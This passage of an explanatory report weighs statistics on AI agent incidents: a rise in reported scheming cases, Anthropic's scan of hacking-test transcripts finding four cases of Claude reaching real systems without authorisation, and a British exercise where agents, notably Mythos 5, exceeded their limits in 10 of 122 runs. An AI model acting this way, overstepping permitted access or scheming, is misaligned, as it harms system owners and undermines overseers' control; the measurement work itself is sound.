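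The number of incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. More attention to scheming therefore doesn't explain the whole increase, but more use of agents might. If the number of agent sessions grew by 37% a month, it would also have risen 4.9-fold over those five months, with no change in the risk per session. Without a count of sessions, nobody can tell whether agents became more dangerous or were just used more.

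In tests, the number of attempts is known, but the rate of incidents varies enormously. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, or about one in 47,000, and later found a fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed. In the British exercise, agents exceeded their limits in ten of 122 runs, or 8%. The two studies counted different things, and the British one deliberately used unfiltered models with internet access. Within that exercise, the figures imply that Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind.
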